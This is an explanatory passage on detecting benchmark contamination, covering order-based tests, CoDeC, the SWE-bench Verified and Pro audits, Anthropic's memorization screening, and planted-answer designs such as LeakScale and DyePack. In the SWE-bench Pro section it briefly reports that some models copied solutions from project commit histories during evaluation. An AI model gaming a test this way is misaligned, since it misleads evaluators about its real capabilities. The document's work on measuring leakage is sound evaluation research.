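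A benchmark's makers have to add canaries and watermarks before they publish it. They can extend the canary idea to the questions themselves by planting test items with secret answers. An auditor choosing among canaries, watermarks and extraction can use only extraction on a benchmark that was published without the other two.

### The order of the questions

The order of a benchmark's questions can serve as a built-in canary. If the makers shuffled the questions before publication, the published order is a random draw from all possible orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a test on this. A model that trained on the file may give the published order a higher probability than other orders, while a model that never saw the file would do so only by chance.

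In the basic version, the auditor calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order and in many shuffled orders. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. To reach much lower p-values with less computing, the team cut the file into 50 pieces, compared the probability of each piece's published order with the average for its shuffles, and used a t-test to check whether the published order was more probable overall. The guarantee for this version is approximate and improves with more data.

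To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text spiked with ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets inserted at least 10 times and missed all three inserted once. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four. A chemist would call this the detection limit, and it applies only to models and test sets of roughly this size.

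They also ran the test on two blanks, models that could not have trained on MMLU. BioMedLM was trained only on biomedical papers, and GPT-2 is older than the MMLU exam questions. The test still flagged at least one of them on 14 of MMLU's 57 files, probably because the questions in those files were not in random order. For example, a file might list similar questions next to each other, and any model would then assign the published order a higher probability. The team excluded the 14 files, but because they chose them after seeing results, the guarantee no longer strictly holds for the rest.

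Across four public models and eight benchmarks, the clearest sign of leakage was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Because there were about 30 tests, that result is borderline significant.

The order test avoids the false-positive problem, but it works only if the company provides the model's token probabilities, the file's original order is random, and the model trained on a word-for-word copy of the file in that order. It would miss paraphrases and questions scattered over many web pages.

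### Reasoning models

Detectors do badly on the many current models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on a random half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and kept the other half unseen. Because the split was random, there was no systematic difference in date or style for a detector to exploit.

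At first, several of the ten detectors separated the two halves well. Wang and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning, a normal step in building a reasoning model, in which the model practices problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The detectors moved toward chance, but the benchmark scores stayed inflated, so the model had not forgotten the leaked material. It had become more confident on both halves, and the difference between them had shrunk.

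When the team instead leaked questions to models that could already reason well, most of the detectors were close to guessing from the start. The leaked solutions had raised the models' confidence on similar unseen questions too. Auditors also usually have to work without the reasoning text a model was trained on, because developers rarely publish it. Wang and colleagues add, citing a survey by Fu and colleagues, that each type of detector rests on different assumptions. A clean result for a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked, even if the detector passed a fair test on another kind of model.

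### CoDeC and its blanks

A newer detector, CoDeC, looks at a whole dataset and does not try to identify individual texts. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the fact that examples usually help a model. If it has never seen a dataset, reading one question from it makes the style of the next one easier to predict. If it has memorized the dataset, the extra question contains little that is new and may disrupt the memorized sequence. CoDeC works in three steps:

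1. It measures the model's average log probability on each text alone.
2. It puts another random text from the same dataset in front and measures again.
3. It reports the percentage of texts on which the model became less confident.

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of it. They report an AUC of 99.9% for telling seen datasets from unseen ones, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for the plain loss.

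These figures come from a comparison much like the ones that Das and colleagues criticized. The seen datasets were parts of large training collections, such as Wikipedia, GitHub code and general web pages. The unseen ones were newer and mostly of other kinds, including benchmarks, news, product reviews, a computer's system log and the team's internal chat messages. All the detectors queried the model, so nobody knows how well a classifier that looked only at the texts would have done. One possible clue is variety, because texts in a varied dataset, such as random web pages, help the model less in predicting one another. The team found that variety explained only part of the pattern, but it did not check for other clues.

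Their fine-tuning experiment is better controlled. They scored ten datasets, trained models on each, and scored them again. The score rose above 90% every time. Since the texts were the same before and after, their date and style cannot explain the rise. But fine-tuning on a single dataset exposes the model to it very heavily, so we can infer little from the result about how the score would respond to a few copies among trillions of tokens.

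The Qwen2.5 models offer a more realistic check. Their developers deliberately trained on the training part of GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, and removed material from the training data that overlapped heavily with the test part. The two parts have the same style, so they are well matched.

| Model | CoDeC score, training part | CoDeC score, test part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 27% |
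| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 11% |

CoDeC ranks the two parts correctly for every model, which is good evidence that it detects real exposure. But the scores also fall as the models get larger. If the 72-billion-parameter model was trained on the same data as the others, CoDeC's thresholds would classify it as unexposed to a dataset that its developers deliberately included. Zawalski and colleagues think larger models rely less on memorization. An auditor who sets a threshold on small models can therefore miss leakage in large ones.

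Other results amount to blanks that read too high. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored over 99% on every dataset, apparently because it kept trying to end the text and start a chat. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, although the model is older than the problems. With only 30 problems, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, but chance alone would not explain the gap between 62% and the 3% scored by an older model, Pythia 1.4B. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score can also come from training on similar material, so it does not prove that the dataset itself leaked.

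### What a perfect detector would leave open

Even a perfect detector would measure only exposure, and the same exposure can inflate a score by very different amounts. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and the detector finds that half of the questions leaked. If the model recalls none of the leaked answers, its clean score is also 80% and the inflation is zero. If it recalls all of them, the rough formula for leakage gives a clean score of 60% and an inflation of 20 points, because getting all of the leaked half and 60% of the other half right yields 80%.

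A stronger detection does not narrow this range. In the spiking experiment by Oren and colleagues, ten copies of one test set gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ and ten copies of another gave one below 10⁻³⁷, but neither number measures how many extra questions the model got right. A CoDeC score of 45% does not mean 45 points of inflation. To estimate the inflation, an auditor has to compare the model's benchmark score with its score on questions whose answers it cannot have learned from a leak.

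## SWE-bench Verified: a coding benchmark retired for leakage

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies had used since 2024 as a standard test of how well models write software. OpenAI said that models had seen some of the tasks in training and that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The faulty tests make the leakage easier to study. If a test rejects every solution except the original, a model should pass only if it knows the original, so the task works somewhat like a blank.

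The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In each case someone had reported a problem, called an issue, and a programmer had fixed it. The evaluation recreates that situation:

1. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. The evaluators apply the patch and run two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it. The other passed both times, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.
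4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tied the new set to safety decisions, because the company's "Medium" risk level for autonomous models depended partly on how well they could complete software tasks alone.

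The original fix, known as the gold patch, is public, and later versions of the project normally include it. A model trained on the current code of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, has therefore been exposed to answers to Django tasks, even if the benchmark was not in its training data. An overlap filter can remove pages that quote a task, but a developer would have to drop much of Django from the training data to remove every copy of the fixes.

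### Fifteen turns of questioning

In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two investigations into whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

One of them was a search for leakage. For every task, GPT-5 prompted three other models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change the instructions, the question and the first words of the other model's reply, and build on what had worked. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new detail about the task the reply revealed, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff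 reviewed the examples the company published.

All three models reproduced original code or task text for some tasks, but the published examples are not equally strong evidence. Gemini's is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave Gemini only a task's ID, and Gemini replied with a close version of the issue's title, the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change, none of which the prompt could have supplied.

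GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and it wrote out the two-line gold patch. A good programmer could have written most of the patch from the hint alone, but the patch also covers a missing password, which the hint does not mention.

The Claude example is weaker than it looks because Opus 4.5 may have remembered only the old code, not the solution. When asked about a fix to Astropy, a toolkit for astronomers, Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix was to delete those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and a model taking the benchmark gets that code at the start of the task. GPT-5's question also already included the fact that the change stopped an automatic conversion.

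A blank would have helped to sort this out. Running the same 15 turns on issues that programmers fixed after the models' training ended would show how often a "strong" grade comes from hints, lucky guesses or familiarity with the older code. Hints are a real risk because the questioner knows the answer and could give some of it away, as a chemist with analyte on her gloves could contaminate a sample. OpenAI's account mentions no such run. OpenAI did try the procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and found fewer and milder cases, with no model producing a complete gold patch. The probe therefore doesn't find strong contamination everywhere. But SWE-bench Pro is also public, and its longer fixes are harder to reproduce in full, so it isn't a clean blank.

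OpenAI also does not say how many tasks had strong contamination or estimate how many points contamination added to scores. It does report evidence, mostly from the other investigation, that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, because they know details that the descriptions leave out.

### Tests that only the original should pass

OpenAI's older model o3 attempted each of the 500 tasks 64 times and did not consistently solve 138 of them. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these 138 tasks, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

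| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the description does not specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the description does not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, is an example of the first kind. The issue is a request for diagrams that include type information. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a function called anything else, the tests crash before checking its work. A task from the mathematics library SymPy is an example of the second kind. The tests check all three bugs that the original change fixed, but the description covers only one.

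These tasks are close to true blanks, although nobody designed them as blanks, as was done for the items in *LeakScale*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2" (it was 4.1) and concluded that the hidden tests would check for the new behavior.

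Leakage added 31/500, or 6.2 percentage points, to the model's score if it explains all 31 successes and affected no other task, but both assumptions are doubtful.

Some of the 31 successes may be good guesses. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might come up with the name `get_annotation` by itself, and a model that knows a project's naming habits is more likely to do so. Repeated attempts also make a correct guess more likely. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a name in one attempt has a 65% chance of guessing it at least once in ten. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 31 successes took.

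An evaluator could measure guessing with tasks that have the same flaw but no public solution, and such tasks may already exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report published with the model in September, describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Anthropic found that DeepSWE's hidden tests, often written for a single reference solution, also rejected valid work. If a model passed a third of such tests on tasks it could not have seen, a similar pass rate on the flawed SWE-bench tasks would not be evidence of leakage.

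OpenAI also doesn't say whether all 31 tasks are among the 82. If they are, GPT-5.2 passed 38% of the flawed tasks. The audit probably also missed some flawed tasks, because it covered only tasks that o3 failed at least some of the time. The tasks with the strongest leakage were the least likely to enter the audit, because o3 would have solved a flawed task every time if it had memorized the solution.

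Scores on the well-made tasks could be inflated too. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones and 369 of the other 418. Suppose it can also recall 38% of the fixes it could not have worked out, on good and flawed tasks alike. By the rough formula for leakage, it would have solved about 339 of the well-made tasks unaided. The other 30 successes inflate its overall score by another 6 percentage points, for a total of about 12. If the model's memory helps only with hidden details such as `edit_only`, the well-made tasks add nothing to the inflation. If all 31 successes on the flawed tasks were guesses, those tasks add nothing either.

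The flaws lower the score while leakage raises it, which also makes it difficult to decide what to correct for. Subtracting 6.2 points from the 80% in this example gives 73.8%, an estimate of the model's score on the same 500 tasks if it had not seen the hidden details. Leaving out the flawed tasks gives 369/418, or 88%, which is closer to how often the model can solve a properly described problem and is the figure an evaluator needs when judging dangerous capabilities.

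### Scores above the ceiling

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without leakage, a model that had not been exposed to leaked material could score at most 418 out of 500 (83.6%). Two months after OpenAI's report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and had doubted that 93.9% was possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports 95.5%.

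That last score means Mythos 5 solved an average of 477.5 tasks per trial. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks every time, it must have passed an average of at least 59.5 of the 82 flawed ones, or 73%. It may have remembered the hidden requirements or become very good at guessing them, or the engineers may have wrongly judged some tasks impossible. So readers can no longer assume that a score in the nineties on this benchmark counts only problems solved from their descriptions.

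### Anthropic's memorization auditor

Anthropic kept the benchmark for a while and tried to remove the effect of leakage. Its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a screening of three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Another Claude model compared each patch a model had written with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the written patch was memorized.

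The auditor looked for signs such as a distinctive comment copied from the original, or identical code where a programmer could easily have written something different. It had instructions to ignore similarities that any competent solution would share. A simpler program separately flagged patches that copied comments at length. If either method flagged any attempt by any model in the comparison, Anthropic removed the task for all the models and recalculated the scores.

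No single cutoff is obviously right, so Anthropic tried the whole range. A cutoff of 1 keeps every task, and lower cutoffs remove tasks on weaker evidence of memorization. Anthropic set its reference cutoff of 0.7 to catch as much memorization as possible, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. At that cutoff, Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The last column below subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead, so the leads after filtering were at least this large.

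| Benchmark | Tasks screened | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after filtering, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement between the two models, while OpenAI was asking about the scores themselves. Anthropic's conclusion can be true even if leakage raised both scores.

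The auditor was also not tested with a blank or a spike. A blank could be a set of patches for issues newer than the model's training data, where any flag is a false alarm. A spike could be a set of patches from a model deliberately trained on the gold patches, to measure how many the auditor catches. Without these controls, the auditor's error rates are unknown. Trying every cutoff shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on the cutoff, but it can't identify a memorized patch that the auditor scored near zero. If a model has memorized only the name `edit_only` and generates the rest of the code, its patch might contain very little evidence for the auditor to find.

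Even when a flag is correct, memorization may not have raised the score. In one case Mythos Preview devised, implemented and tested a solution, and only then seemed to recall the original, whose helper functions it reproduced exactly. Its own version might well have passed.

### Why dropping tasks can mislead

The coding scores in the IronLLM report suggest that removing flagged tasks also changes how hard the benchmark is. The table shows how this can make the resulting score too high or too low. In both cases, a model attempts 100 tasks and passes ten that the auditor flags, and the evaluator drops those ten.

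| | Ten false alarms | Ten hard tasks, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 80% | 85% |
| Score without the flagged tasks | 70/90 = 77.8% | 75/90 = 83.3% |
| Score the model would have had without leakage | 80% | 78% |
| Inflation according to the filter | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |
| True inflation | 0 | 7 points |

In the first case, the model produced all its correct patches without recalling the original fixes, but some of them resembled those fixes. An auditor that looks for resemblance to a correct solution tends to flag successes, so dropping the flagged tasks lowers the score even if nothing leaked. In the second case, the model recalled the fixes for ten hard tasks, only three of which it could have solved without recall. Dropping all ten removes the leaked successes, but it also removes seven tasks that the model would otherwise have failed, which leaves a set of tasks that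 is easier than the full set.

Anthropic's results look more like the second case. When it relaxed the filter and put flagged tasks back, the pass rates of two older models, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged tasks were therefore harder than average for the older models. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the more difficult ones.

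As a rough estimate, suppose the full 3.5-point drop occurred on SWE-bench Verified and the filter removed 15% of its tasks. Mythos Preview would then have led Opus 4.6 by 9.6 points on the remaining tasks and by about 33 points on the flagged ones. Part of that larger lead could be recall, but the filter can't separate recall from the effect of task difficulty. Even without leakage, a stronger model can have its biggest advantage on hard tasks, since both models already solve most of the easy ones.

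Anthropic also points out that Mythos Preview improved on internal coding benchmarks that were not in any training corpus, where neither leakage nor the auditor's mistakes could have produced the gain.

The same system card describes a test much closer to a procedural blank, for a different benchmark. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it. Anthropic knew that some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the training data, so it reran the questions with no web access and with the model's separate reasoning step turned off. Correct answers would then have to come mainly from what the model had learned in training. The score was 24.0%. Some of the replies were long and contained deduction, so Anthropic also examined replies of up to 5,000 tokens separately, and 15.1% of the answers in those were correct. Anthropic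 considers the 15.1% figure a better upper bound on memorization.

This blank still can't be subtracted directly, because the model could have found many of the remembered answers by searching. If it recalled 15.1% of answers regardless of how hard they were to find, the rough formula gives a score of about 84.6% without leakage, meaning that leakage added only 2.3 points. The estimate is crude, but it comes from a measurement made with the same questions and the same model, and the SWE-bench screening has no such measurement.

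The screening did not become routine. The June system card for Mythos 5, a new model with a higher score, only refers readers to the April screening. By September, Anthropic too had dropped SWE-bench Verified from its reports.

### The replacement

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's set of longer and more realistic coding tasks. A day later *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from it, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient, whereas OpenAI had complained of tests that were too strict. One task is to add a way to register on a forum without an email address, but the tests always supply one, so a patch that ignores the request can pass.

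Another task, from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, involves a comparison called "is not one of". The original programmer mistakenly made it behave like "is one of", and the tests contain the same mistake. They check whether 3 is absent from a list of three other numbers and expect "false", so a correct solution fails. This task could be a better blank than one with a missing function name, because more skilled models should be less likely to pass. However, a careless model could repeat the mistake by copying the code for the neighboring comparison.

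OpenAI then ran its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined each flagged task several times inside the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

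The ceiling argument is harder to apply here because a lenient test raises scores without any leakage. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. If all the other broken tasks were impossible, an unexposed model could score at most 75% to 77%. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is slightly above that limit. But this is weak evidence of leakage, because some of those other tasks may be difficult rather than impossible.

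Some models had also obtained solutions during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Anthropic's auditor would have trouble distinguishing this copying from memorization because it compares only the finished patches, which look the same in either case.

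OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. In September, Anthropic was still reporting a SWE-bench Pro score, 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1.

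## LeakScale: test items whose answers cannot be worked out

The flawed SWE-bench tasks were accidental blanks, and nobody knows how often a model that had never seen the fixes would correctly guess the tasks' hidden details. An evaluator who builds a blank on purpose can determine the rate of correct guesses in advance. The crudest way to do this is to give the scoring program nothing to score.

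### Running the test on nothing

*BIABench* (2026) tests AI agents that analyze microscope images. The team ran its scoring program on an empty folder, which scored zero on all 16 tasks, as did a report that described a full analysis but included no results. The team also checked the top of the scale by submitting the correct answers, which scored about 1.0.

Some well-known benchmarks fail this check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports results for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent running GPT-4o had passed only 35% of the airline tasks. The agent that did nothing could pass because some customers in the test ask for things the rules forbid, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring program passes any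 agent that leaves the database unchanged on those tasks. A second dummy agent, which replied with the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks, because a few tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text.

Subtracting the do-nothing score of 38% would leave the GPT-4o agent with −3%. An agent that does nothing passes every impossible task, but a working agent can fail one by granting the request, so the 38% is not a constant background in every score. The benchmark's developers have to fix the scoring instead.

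A nonzero reading can be harmless if readers know about it. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, reports that a script pressing random keys averages 31.31 points, partly because the benchmark gives credit for reaching the end. An earlier run of the script had passed four of the checks too easily, so the team tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) includes simulated medical data with no drug targets to find, and an agent earns 15 points for naming none. Six of the eight runs that earned those points had submitted nothing, so the 15 points could reflect either good judgment or an unfinished run.

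No trained model produced these dummy submissions, so none of their points come from leakage. Their points measure how much unearned credit the scoring gives.

### Leaving out the question

Another kind of blank keeps the model but hides the question and shows only the answer options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on items held out of the fine-tuning. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, 83% on a version of TruthfulQA where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. A GPT-4 model wrote the wrong options that MMLU-Pro added, which may have made them easier to tell from the right ones.

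*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines how models answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a Gemini model picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

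Other correct answers took more skill. GPT-5 got 55.7% on the ARC science questions from the options alone, and models often tried to infer the question. When they did this and answered correctly, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues cannot rule out that the models remembered some of the questions. An options-only score can therefore reflect badly written options, real skill and leakage. To isolate leakage, an evaluator needs items on which neither badly written options nor skill helps.

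### A key and four values

Singh built such items for LeakScale, released in September 2026. Each item is a small programming task with one piece missing. For example, the task might be to list every record whose value is at least some threshold, where the missing threshold is 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each item also has an arbitrary code, called its key. A private list links each key to one of the four candidates, and nothing in the task hints at which one. The prompt explains this and tells the model to guess if it does not remember the answer. Without access to the list, even a perfect programmer would average 25%.

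Several precautions keep the figure at 25%. The model only chooses a value, and a fixed program supplies the rest of the code, so programming skill doesn't help. Singh ran all four versions of the code on hidden test data beforehand and kept an item only if the correct value passed every test and each wrong value failed at least a quarter of them. Without that check, two values could both count as correct. For example, thresholds of 3 and 5 give the same list if the data contain no 3s or 4s. The correct values fall equally often in each of the four positions on the screen and each of the four ranks from lowest to highest, so a model that always picks the first option or the largest number still scores 25%.

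LeakScale has 2,048 items, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for querying databases. Singh calls them families because each comes in three wordings.

To leak the items, Singh fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while leaving its original weights alone. For each model and programming language, adapter A trained on the answers to one half of the items and adapter B on the answers to the other half. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, as 32 copies in each of two formats. Both adapters also trained on equal amounts of unrelated material. Every item then went to the model 16 times under each adapter, and the effect of the leak is

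effect = average over items of (accuracy under the adapter that trained on the item − accuracy under the other adapter)

Suppose adapter A trained on an item and gets it right 6 times out of 16, while adapter B gets it right 4 times. That item contributes 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points, to the average.

Each item is its own control, so it doesn't matter if some are easier than others. Both accuracies also come from fine-tuned models, which matters because fine-tuning can change a model's answers even when the training data contains no leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, fine-tuned a small model on leaked answers without their questions and saw what looked like an effect, but matched runs without the leak showed that it was only drift. Adapter B's result on adapter A's items is much closer to a true procedural blank than a question written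 after training is, because adapter B went through everything adapter A did except the leak of those items.

### What the leak added

The table gives accuracy on the original wording in percent and the effects in percentage points. "Paraphrased" tasks have new wording, and "renamed" tasks have new names for the database columns or data fields.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect, paraphrased | Effect, renamed |
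|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

In the blanks, all four unexposed accuracies are within 0.4 points of 25%, so the items did not reveal their answers. All twelve effects are positive, and none of their 95% intervals includes zero.

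The size of the effects is harder to interpret. By the rough formula for leakage, Gemma recalled 10.66/74.99, or about 14%, of the SQL answers it would otherwise have missed, and Mistral about 4%. That seems low for answers that appeared 64 times each. One likely reason is that Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their full strength. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses, was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 in the other three cases. Singh fixed these settings before collecting the final results, so Singh did not tune them to produce a particular outcome. Other settings would probably have given larger or smaller effects.

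The results for reworded items are also less surprising than they look, because the key and its answer are the same in all three versions. One of the two training formats consisted of little more than the key and the four values. A model that has learned which value goes with a key can ignore the rest of the task. Singh takes the results as evidence that the effect of a leak outlasts the exact wording, but a paraphrased exam question contains no key, so the model has to recognize it by its content.

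The design has other limits. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the items, so the intervals cover variation between items but not between training runs. Each adapter learned 512 answers at once, so learning one may have interfered with learning another, and leaking a single item could have a different effect. Singh also leaked the answers through concentrated fine-tuning of a finished model, whereas in ordinary leakage a few copies of a question are scattered among trillions of tokens. LeakScale does not estimate how much those scattered copies add to a score.

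### Planting blanks before release

The makers of a benchmark could mix items like these with the real questions before publishing it. They would have to include the arbitrary answers in the published file, since unpublished answers cannot leak. A model trained on the file would learn these answers along with the real ones, while a model that had not seen the file would have to guess. The evaluator would also need to block web access during the test, or an agent could look up the file.

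Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, developed a version for ordinary multiple-choice questions, with a name taken from the packets of dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. It works as follows:

1. Before release, the makers write several trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition".
2. For each phrase, they draw one answer letter at random as its target.
3. They add each phrase to a group of questions and publish the target as the correct answer to all of them.
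4. When they test a model later, they find the letter it chooses most often for each phrase, and count how many of those letters match the targets.

With K answer letters, a clean model matches any one target with probability 1/K. As with a canary, this holds for any clean model because the draw was random. The number of matches across B phrases then follows a binomial distribution. With eight phrases and ten letters, the chance of matching all eight is one in 100 million, and the chance of matching at least seven is

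8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.00000073

The team fine-tuned five open models for one pass on test sets that contained these phrases. On two multiple-choice benchmarks with eight phrases, the contaminated models matched seven or eight targets, while the clean ones matched at most one. A single phrase was not enough to tell contaminated models from clean ones, since two of the five clean models matched the only target on MMLU-Pro by chance.

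These probabilities describe only the risk of a false accusation. If a model doesn't learn the link between a phrase and its letter, DyePack will miss the leak. On a set of open-ended instructions, the contaminated Llama-2 model matched only four of eight targets. A clean model would do that about once in 200 tries, so the evidence was still good but far weaker than for multiple choice. A developer who knows about the phrases could also remove those questions or train the model to ignore the phrases.

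Planted items take up space without measuring ability. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane suggested a way to avoid this in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (2025). They give each question several correct answers and publish only one, chosen at random. For instance, a question could ask for 7 × 8 plus either 1 or 2, whichever the solver prefers. Both 57 and 58 are correct, but the answer key contains only one. A model that can do the arithmetic matches the key half the time, and a score well above 50% suggests that it has seen the key. A score of 40% would mean that the model can solve about 80% of the questions.

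This works best for strong models. If a model can solve 60% of the questions, its clean score is 30%, and a leak could add nearly 20 points before the score passed the ceiling. Until then, the leak would look like ability. LeakScale's items avoid this problem because every model has the same clean score, 25%.

### How many blanks an auditor needs

Currie's critical level and detection limit also apply to planted items. Suppose a benchmark contains 400 of them with four options each. A clean model gets 25% on average, with a standard deviation of

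√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.0217, or 2.17 percentage points

Because the evaluator knows the mean of the blank exactly, the smaller of Currie's factors applies, and the critical level is 25 + 1.645 × 2.17, or about 28.6%. A model must therefore answer at least 115 of the 400 items correctly to be flagged. About one clean model in 20 would score that high by luck.

The detection limit is the true accuracy at which a leak goes undetected only 5% of the time. Currie's factor of 3.29, which NIST lists for a well-known blank, gives 32.1%. That factor assumes a constant spread, but the spread of test scores increases slightly as accuracy rises from 25% toward 50%. Allowing for this raises the limit to about 32.4%. To reach it, a model would have to recall about a tenth of the planted answers it could not guess.

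| Planted items | Critical level | Detection limit | Share of answers recalled at the detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.1% | 40.2% | 20% |
| 400 | 28.6% | 32.4% | 10% |
| 1,600 | 26.8% | 28.6% | 5% |

Halving the smallest detectable recall takes four times as many items. Adding answer options is an easier way to lower it. With ten options instead of four, 400 items would detect recall of about 6%, because lucky guesses are rarer. Asking the same item many times is not a substitute for more items, since a model that favors an answer will tend to repeat it. Singh therefore calculated uncertainty from the number of items rather than from the models' 589,824 answers.

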